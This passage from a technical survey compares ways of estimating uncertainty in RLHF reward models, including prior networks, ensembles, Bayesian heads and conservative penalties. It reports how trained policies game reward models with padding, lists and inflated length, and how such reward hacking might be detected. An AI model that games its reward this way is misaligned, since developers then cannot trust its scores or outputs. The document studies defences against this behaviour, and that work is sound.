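No method had the best ranking score throughout. The choice of backbone mattered most, especially for the small heads and the Bayesian linear head, which can't change the embeddings they receive. Both did much better on the Skywork backbones than on ordinary Qwen 3 backbones, where they did worse than the adapters and dropout.

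Some of the gain from Skywork comes from accuracy, which the ranking score rewards directly, but the Skywork models also had a better balance between confident right answers and confident wrong ones. Larger backbones brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence in larger models. Calibration was similar across methods, although the bound error of the small heads rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model.

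The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback, the dataset the researchers used to tune every method.

*RewardUQ* did not test additive prior networks, and its ensemble of small heads is a weak substitute. A penalty pulls each head toward its starting weights, but the loss divides this penalty by the number of weights in the head. With a 4,000-number embedding and standard starting weights, the penalty at its strongest setting would be only about 0.0007 if every weight moved by its typical starting size, while the data loss starts at about 0.69. For two of the ten backbones, tuning removed the penalty. The heads may therefore have behaved much like an ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights.

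Results were also mixed in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which measured reward error on the examples to which each method assigned the least uncertainty. Ensembles and dropout generally had lower errors on these examples than on randomly chosen ones, but the advantage varied across three preference datasets. Uninformative intervals are less likely to do well on this measure, because intervals of equal width can't rank the examples.

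*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tested the two kinds of uncertainty separately, one with inconsistent labels and the other with unfamiliar data. Its ensemble baselines did poorly at representing the inconsistent labels, which is a fault only if the spread is supposed to include rater disagreement.

### The Bayesian linear head as an alternative to random priors

For an embedding φ, the Bayesian linear head computes

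u = √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), where H = sum over comparisons of ddᵀ + λI.

As before, d is the difference between the two responses' embeddings, and λ is the prior precision. This has the same form as the linear posterior that random priors sample from, so a linear head doesn't need an ensemble to approximate it.

The formula has no sampling error and covers every direction of the embedding, whereas an ensemble of 20 independent linear heads estimates a standard deviation with a typical error of about 16% and can't vary in more than 19 directions. The formula also adds no random offset to the mean reward and needs no trainable network to cancel a prior. With a 4,000-number embedding, H has 16 million entries, far fewer than the number of parameters in a typical backbone. Tests of whether random priors improve a reward model should therefore include this formula as a baseline.

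The version in *RewardUQ* is an approximation. To reduce the computation needed for updates, it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which reflects how little information a single choice contains. In the earlier example with nine comparisons of thoroughness, this would make the variance 0.1 instead of about 0.31. In the published formulas, the fit also averages the loss over n comparisons while H sums over them, so the same λ implies a prior n times tighter for the reward than for the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* sets β to 0.5 for this head and 2 for the small heads and dropout, which moves the interval further from that of an exact posterior.

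Like random priors, the Bayesian head depends on a chosen scale, here set through λ, and can't detect differences that the embedding leaves out. Random priors are more clearly useful when the reward is a nonlinear function of the embedding, because an exact formula is no longer available.

### A Kalman filter for small reward models

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, took another approach to computing a posterior. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, which keeps a Gaussian estimate of a model's weights and updates it after each observation. A full covariance matrix for even a small network would be large: 5,000 weights would need 25 million entries. PreferenceEKF therefore allows the weights to vary only along 200 directions:

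θ = θ* + Az.

The starting weights θ* come from ordinary training on a small initial dataset, and the matrix A contains the main directions in which the weights moved during that training. The filter estimates the 200 numbers in z. After each choice, it shifts the estimates in proportion to the difference between the choice and the predicted probability, then reduces their variance. A developer can draw any number of reward models from the resulting distribution over z.

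The researchers tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated robot-control and navigation tasks with 60 artificial comparisons each, using reward models with two hidden layers of 64 units. They compared it with an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation (which fits a Gaussian around the best weights), and random sampling of the last layer's weights. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out choices at least as well as all four. It was about five times as fast as the ensemble, and it kept its lead when every method used only five samples.

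The evidence on calibration is more limited, since it comes from one task and three random seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ordinary calibration error, but the ensemble had a slightly better Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes). Both measures assess the average prediction, so they don't show whether the spread was larger where the reward was wrong. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed similarly.

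Some of the design's assumptions could also make the spread too small. A choice at even odds has a variance of 0.25, but the filter uses a fixed noise variance of 0.07, so it treats each such choice as at least 3.6 times as informative as the Bradley–Terry model implies. And if A comes from the initial training path, the reward models can't differ in directions that the initial training never moved in, which is where a prior network is meant to create disagreement. Zhou and Biyik also tried random directions, which did as well or better once there were enough of them.

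The paper leaves a comparison with epistemic neural networks to future work and says it is unclear whether the method would suit reward models the size of large language models. None of the methods predicted choices well when the labels came from a crowd of human annotators with differing preferences.

### Reward models that do contain prior networks

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues come closer to testing additive priors in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026). Their process reward model predicts the chance that an unfinished solution will lead to the right answer. They could estimate the true chance by having a language model finish each solution 16 times and counting the successes, which let them measure the reward's error directly.

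The model has 20 heads on a shared backbone, each with a fixed prior network of the same shape and a prior scale of 10. Across four benchmarks, its mean squared error was 0.173, compared with 0.209 for a standard process reward model. The model also contains a network that gives more weight to heads with higher predicted reliability, and a rule that favours lower predictions. Removing either one made the results worse. The researchers did not report results without the priors, so the improvement can't be credited to them.

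They varied the prior scale over 0.1, 1, 10 and 50, and judged each value by how often the model picked a correct answer from 16 candidates. This measures the final reward after all the reweighting, not how spread relates to error. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) left the prior scale of its epistemic reward model at the software library's default of 1.0.

Other work measures only how large the disagreement is. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained 10 reward models and found that the median variance of their rewards for the same response was above 3.81 in every dataset. Some of that variance could come from offsets that don't affect preferences, and a large variance doesn't show that the rewards are wrong. None of these studies removes the priors from a reward model, or changes their scale, and then measures how well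 the spread tracks the error.

### Withholding a topic or style

A random split of preference data is poorly suited to such a test, because the prior scale matters most in directions that neither part of the data measures. For example, with 900 evenly split comparisons of thoroughness, raising the prior variance from 1 to 4 changes the posterior variance by only 0.3%, so held-out comparisons of thoroughness could hardly distinguish the two priors.

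Qiao and colleagues ran a more demanding test by removing a geometry dataset from training and then testing an ordinary process reward model on it. Errors were centred around zero on held-out problems from a dataset that remained in training, but they were much larger on the geometry problems. The same language models had labelled both datasets, so a change of labeller couldn't explain the larger errors. The experiment used a single reward head, so it didn't test whether an ensemble with priors would have shown a larger spread on geometry.

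A fuller version for preference data would withhold every comparison involving a particular topic or style, such as legal questions or answers with citations. The researchers would also have to remove those comparisons from the tuning data and any earlier preference training of the backbone, which would rule out a backbone like Skywork's unless they could search its 26 million pairs. They would then train otherwise identical reward models with several prior scales, including zero, and add a Bayesian linear head for comparison.

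Measuring the error requires many ratings of each withheld pair. If raters are evenly split, the observed share preferring one response has a standard error of 0.10 with 25 raters and 0.05 with 100. The researchers could subtract the sampling variance from the mean squared error and compare the result with the ensemble's variance, both inside and outside the withheld region.

Developers would need more than one region to choose a scale, however many pairs each region contained. If every withheld pair in a region depends mainly on the reward's weight on length, all the errors come from one unknown number. If the true weight were 0.5, a prior variance of 4 would look far too large, even if 4 were right on average across topics. Even with 20 independent regions, the estimate of the right variance would have a relative error of about 32%. Developers could choose the scale on some regions and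 check it on others.

Adding a few labels from the withheld region would test whether the uncertainty is epistemic. If it is, the spread should shrink along with the error as labels are added. If the spread shrinks but the error stays large, the embedding may lack information that raters use. If the spread stays large after many labels, the trainable network may be unable to cancel its prior. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) does something similar with 100 reward heads on a 2-billion-parameter backbone. It uses one to five labelled examples from a new set of preferences to give more weight to the heads that predict those examples well, which worked better than weighting all the heads equally.

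## Using the spread to detect or penalise exploited rewards

Held-out comparisons mostly contain answers like those in the training data, whereas a policy trained against a reward model moves towards answers that the model scores too highly. If the spread rises on those answers, a developer could treat the rise as a warning, or subtract the spread from the reward so that the policy gains less from them. Nearly all the evidence on whether this works comes from ensembles without prior networks.

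### How disagreement changes as a policy trains

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the training labels and stood in for the true reward. Each ensemble had five much smaller members, with 44 million parameters each in most experiments. The members trained on the same data and differed only in their heads' random starting weights and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters.

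When a policy trained on the members' mean reward, the variance between members almost tripled with clean labels and grew about 2.5 times with noisy ones. When the reward included a penalty on this variance, the variance grew by only about 20% with noisy labels.

Variance can rise just because rewards are higher, so a rise doesn't prove exploitation. Suppose two ensemble members rank every answer identically, but one gives rewards 10% above their average and the other 10% below. As the average reward rises from 1 to 5, their standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and their variance grows 25-fold, even if every answer deserves its reward. A stronger test would compare the spread on exploited and good answers with the same mean reward.

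*Helping or Herding?* measures overestimation more directly. The researchers pretrained five T5 language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. All 25 had similar accuracy on held-out preferences. When one 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average reward of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The overestimate therefore appeared less than half as large when measured against models from the same run as when measured against models from other runs.

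### Two rules for lowering uncertain rewards

Coste and colleagues tested two conservative rules. One subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean reward, and the other takes the lowest reward that any ensemble member gives. *Helping or Herding?* used a version of the first rule that subtracts the standard deviation instead.

Suppose four ensemble members with prior networks score three answers to a question. The first is an ordinary explanation. The second is padded with decorative tables, and the reward model overrates it. The third is a correct proof by a method absent from the preference data.

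| | Ordinary explanation | Padded answer | Unusual proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' rewards | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 4.8, −0.2, 4.0, 1.0 | 3.4, 1.0, 2.8, 1.6 |
| Mean | 1.50 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Standard deviation | 0.07 | 2.06 | 0.95 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.43 | 0.34 | 1.25 |
| Lowest member | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.0 |
| True reward | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

The mean reward ranks the padded answer highest, although that answer exploits the reward model. Both conservative rules rank the ordinary explanation highest, so they avoid selecting the padded answer. They also pass over the proof, the best of the three answers, because the priors make the ensemble members disagree about anything unfamiliar.

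Subtracting only half the standard deviation would solve the problem here, with adjusted rewards of 1.46, 1.37 and 1.73. But the right multiplier depends on the prior scale. Doubling the scale would lower the proof's adjusted reward to 1.25, and the ordinary explanation would win again. Halving it would raise the padded answer's adjusted reward to 1.88, enough to beat the ordinary explanation. A variance penalty is even more sensitive to the prior scale, because doubling the scale quadruples the variance on unfamiliar answers.

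The lowest-member rule has no multiplier, but it becomes stricter as the ensemble grows. If the members' rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten is 1.5 below and the lowest of a hundred is 2.5 below. An epinet has no fixed number of members, so the rule's strictness depends on how many indices the developer draws.

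The rule is also vulnerable to the prompt offsets described earlier, because if one member's rewards for a prompt are all far below the others', that member will usually determine the result alone. *Helping or Herding?* limited the offsets with a loss term similar to the one in *RewardUQ*.

### Results without prior networks

In the study by Coste and colleagues, neither conservative rule led to overoptimisation when the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. With noisy labels, the final true reward under these rules was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. Averaging the ensemble's rewards also improved on a single model, but it still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

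In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on one shared network also reduced overoptimisation.

*Helping or Herding?* used human preference data and reached less favourable conclusions. The table shows how often the summary picked as the best of 64, or the dialogue answer picked as the best of 32, beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model.

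| Reward used to pick the answer | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Different fine-tuning seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Different pretraining seeds helped more than different fine-tuning seeds. A separate language model also served as a judge, because the original judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. Under this second judge, different pretraining seeds still had the advantage on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

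In these results the benefit came from averaging the members, and subtracting their standard deviation slightly lowered the win rate. With the smallest reward models, however, the penalty raised the win rate on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1%. Coste and colleagues also used small models, and they optimised much harder. A penalty may therefore help most when the reward model is weak and the policy is optimised hard against it.

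Some errors remained even with different pretraining seeds. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half of their answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes, so disagreement between members could not prevent them.

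None of these ensembles had prior networks. Outside language models, *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added prior networks to a penalised ensemble that predicts future rewards from a fixed dataset. The ensemble outperformed the baselines whether or not it had priors. Among reward models, the closest case is Qiao and colleagues' process reward model, but they didn't isolate the effect of its priors. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether additive priors or an epinet improve a penalty on a language model's rewards.

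### One formula for the different rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* is a theoretical paper that derives the mean, the lowest member and the variance penalty from a single formula. It imagines an adversary who can make the distribution of possible rewards worse, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence from the original. With a cost of κ per unit of divergence, the worst-case reward is

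−κ · log(average over members of e^(−r/κ)).

When κ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and the formula gives the mean. As κ approaches zero, it gives the lowest member's reward. If the rewards are Gaussian with variance s², the formula gives the mean minus s²/(2κ).

The Gaussian version can fail badly with real ensembles. Suppose eight members give an answer a reward of 3 and two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.56. With κ = 0.25, the full formula gives −0.60, but the Gaussian version gives −2.92, which is far below the lowest member's reward.

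The paper suggests using the policy's KL penalty as κ, so the developer has one less number to tune. With the penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, the variance multiplier would be 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 in their reinforcement learning runs. The paper allows the two coefficients to differ, and suggests that tuned multipliers may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. A developer who adopted the larger multiplier would need a very accurate prior scale.

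Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly. According to the paper, the typical error with K members is √(2/(K − 1)) of the true variance, which is 71% for five members and 14% for 100. Small heads make it practical to train 100 members, but adding members doesn't correct a wrong prior scale.

### Why errors in the spread cost more than in exploration

A developer who uses the spread to choose comparisons will send a rater an uninformative pair when the spread is overstated. The ensemble then trains on the rater's choice, and the spread on similar pairs falls. The mistake wastes one label, and training partly corrects it if the trainable networks can cancel their priors.

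A penalty offers no such correction. If the spread on a good but unusual answer is too large, the policy learns to avoid such answers. Raters then see fewer of them, so the spread stays high. This could happen even if the system sends the most uncertain pairs to raters, because the penalised policy would stop writing the answers that raters need to judge. A developer could avoid this by using an unpenalised policy to write candidates for labelling. The 2026 system from Asghari and colleagues avoids it by training the policy on a point estimate, without a penalty.

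Understating the spread causes a different problem, because the policy can then exploit the reward model. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains what a conservative rule guarantees. Let r̄ be the mean reward, r the true reward and u the penalty, and suppose that r lies between r̄ − u and r̄ + u for every answer. The rule chooses the answer with the highest r̄ − u, so

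r(chosen) ≥ r̄(chosen) − u(chosen) ≥ r̄(best) − u(best) ≥ r(best) − 2u(best).

The loss is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best answer. In the example with the proof, the limit is 1.9 and the actual loss is 1.5. Wider intervals weaken the guarantee gradually, but if the interval for one overrated answer is too narrow, the guarantee no longer holds and the policy may choose that answer.

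Another reason random priors suit exploration better than penalising exploited rewards is that exploration works if some member gives an untried answer a high reward, whereas the lowest-member rule needs some member to give each exploited answer a low one. *VIPeR* (2023), a paper on learning from fixed datasets, similarly says that random value functions produce optimism naturally but that getting pessimism from them "can be tricky".

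With ten independent priors centred on zero, the chance that all ten raise the reward of a given unfamiliar answer is 1 in 1,024. But a policy doesn't pick answers at random, because it is trained to raise the reward. In a 4,000-dimensional embedding space, the weight vectors of ten random linear priors are nearly perpendicular. Moving an answer's embedding along the sum of those vectors raises all ten rewards by nearly the same amount, so the spread hardly changes. Nobody has shown whether a policy could write text with such an embedding.

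Even an exact Bayesian posterior would not by itself justify a penalty, because choosing the answer with the highest mean reward would already maximise the expected true reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives an optimistic rule, in which uncertainty raises the reward, from a standard Bayesian treatment of reinforcement learning. It gets a penalty only by adding the adversary. A penalty is best understood as protection against errors in the reward model, but its size depends on the spread, which comes from the same model.

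### Measuring distance instead of disagreement

A single reward model can also penalise unfamiliar answers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses the embedding to keep what predicts preferences and discard the rest. They subtracted a multiple of the distance

√((s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m)),

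where s is the compressed embedding of an answer, and m and S are the mean and covariance of the embeddings of answers from the policy before reinforcement learning. This Mahalanobis distance counts a change as large if it is large compared with the usual variation in that direction.

GPT-4 identified answers with known signs of exploitation, such as repetition or excessive caution. Across four language models, these answers were clear outliers in the compressed embedding. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's embedding did not reliably correspond to exploited answers.

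Most of the improvement on helpfulness came without the distance penalty. With Llama 2, policies trained on the bottleneck model without the penalty beat those trained on a variance-penalised ensemble in 48.7% of comparisons and lost 15.6%. With the penalty, they won 50.3% and lost 15.9%. The penalty helped more on prompts about harmful requests, where the policy trained with it beat the one trained without it in 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3%.

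For a linear reward head, a random prior adds nothing to a suitable distance, because the Bayesian linear head's posterior variance is already a squared distance based on the differences between compared answers. Miao and colleagues similarly prove that their penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimism in the compressed embedding.

Their distance, however, is measured from the starting policy's answers, whereas the posterior variance depends on the comparisons. Suppose the starting policy's answers vary widely in politeness, but the two answers in every comparison are equally polite. An unusually polite answer is then close to the starting policy's answers, so their distance misses the uncertainty about its reward that the posterior variance captures. Random priors could still help with nonlinear heads, but nobody has compared an ensemble of such heads with a distance on the same embedding.

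Yu, Wu and Block (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They trained a network to copy a fixed network's outputs on a language model's ordinary answers, then used the copying error described earlier as a penalty. The fixed network was either random or the reward model's own early layers.

On school mathematics problems, the reward model alone reached a peak accuracy of 78.9%, which fell to 71.2% with 512 candidates. The best penalty from the random network raised the accuracy with 512 candidates to 74.9%, recovering about half of the loss, but slightly lowered the peak. A penalty based on the reward model's own features gave 81.0% with 512 candidates and a peak of 82.1%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the fixed network needs to represent something relevant to the task.

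This is evidence against relying on randomness alone, although the experiment did not use an additive prior or train on preference comparisons. The task also favoured familiar answers. Picking the answer with the lowest copying error, without using the reward model, gave 79.8%. A penalty on unfamiliarity would do worse on problems where the language model's usual answer is wrong.

Yu and colleagues also found that the copying networks with lower training error often gave worse penalties, because they copied the features of unfamiliar answers too well. An additive prior has the same weakness if the trainable network cancels it far from the data.

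### Exploits that look familiar

The main argument against using priors in a penalty is that they signal unfamiliarity, while many exploits rely on something the reward model learned from its data. If raters usually chose longer answers, training cancels the priors' disagreement about length, and every member learns to reward it. This is less extreme than the case in which two answers share an embedding, since the reward model can detect the difference in length but still values it wrongly.

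The results in *Helping or Herding?* support part of this argument. About 8% of the answers in the preference data contained a list, so a single list is not unusual. The trained policy wrote lists half the time. Only this frequency is unusual, and the spread on an individual answer cannot reveal it. A developer could detect it by comparing how often lists appear before and after training.

The doubled summaries, however, were much longer than those in the preference data. A policy rarely stops at a familiar amount of padding, so an exploit that begins with a familiar feature may still produce unfamiliar answers, and nonlinear priors could make ensemble members disagree about them. This is the best reply to the argument. In one example from Yu and colleagues, a long, wrong answer with the highest reward among 1,000 candidates fell to 996th after the penalty. They attribute the drop partly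 to the answer's failure to follow the required format, so it may have been penalised for its format rather than its length.

A reward model's embedding can contain the information needed to detect exploitation. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to find weaknesses in a reward model and a separate auditor to recognise exploitative answers from the reward model's internal representations. An auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others. But the auditor was trained to recognise exploitation, whereas a random prior responds to every unfamiliar direction alike. Miao and colleagues' finding that outliers in ordinary embeddings are unreliable is another reason to doubt that an untrained network would be enough.

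*Helping or Herding?* predicted, without testing any, that epistemic neural networks might fail in the same way as ensembles, because their uncertainty does not necessarily grow with distance from the data. The concern is reasonable, since epinets did little better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images, as described earlier. A prior with a suitable scale could do better on answers whose embeddings are far from the data, but it could not correct a mistaken preference that the data support.

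It also leaves the base model's errors in the mean reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traced differences between reward models to the Llama and Gemma models they started from, and found that the differences persisted when the preference data were the same. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model. Adding priors to heads that share one base could widen the spread of rewards, but on average it would not shift the mean away from such a bias.

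A different approach is to lower the reward of whatever the policy currently exploits, whether or not it looks unfamiliar. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give low rewards to the answers a policy selects, while still fitting the preference data. This could make the reward model favour long answers less if something other than length, such as thoroughness, could also explain the data. If raters chose longer answers for their length, lowering the reward for length would make the model fit their choices worse.
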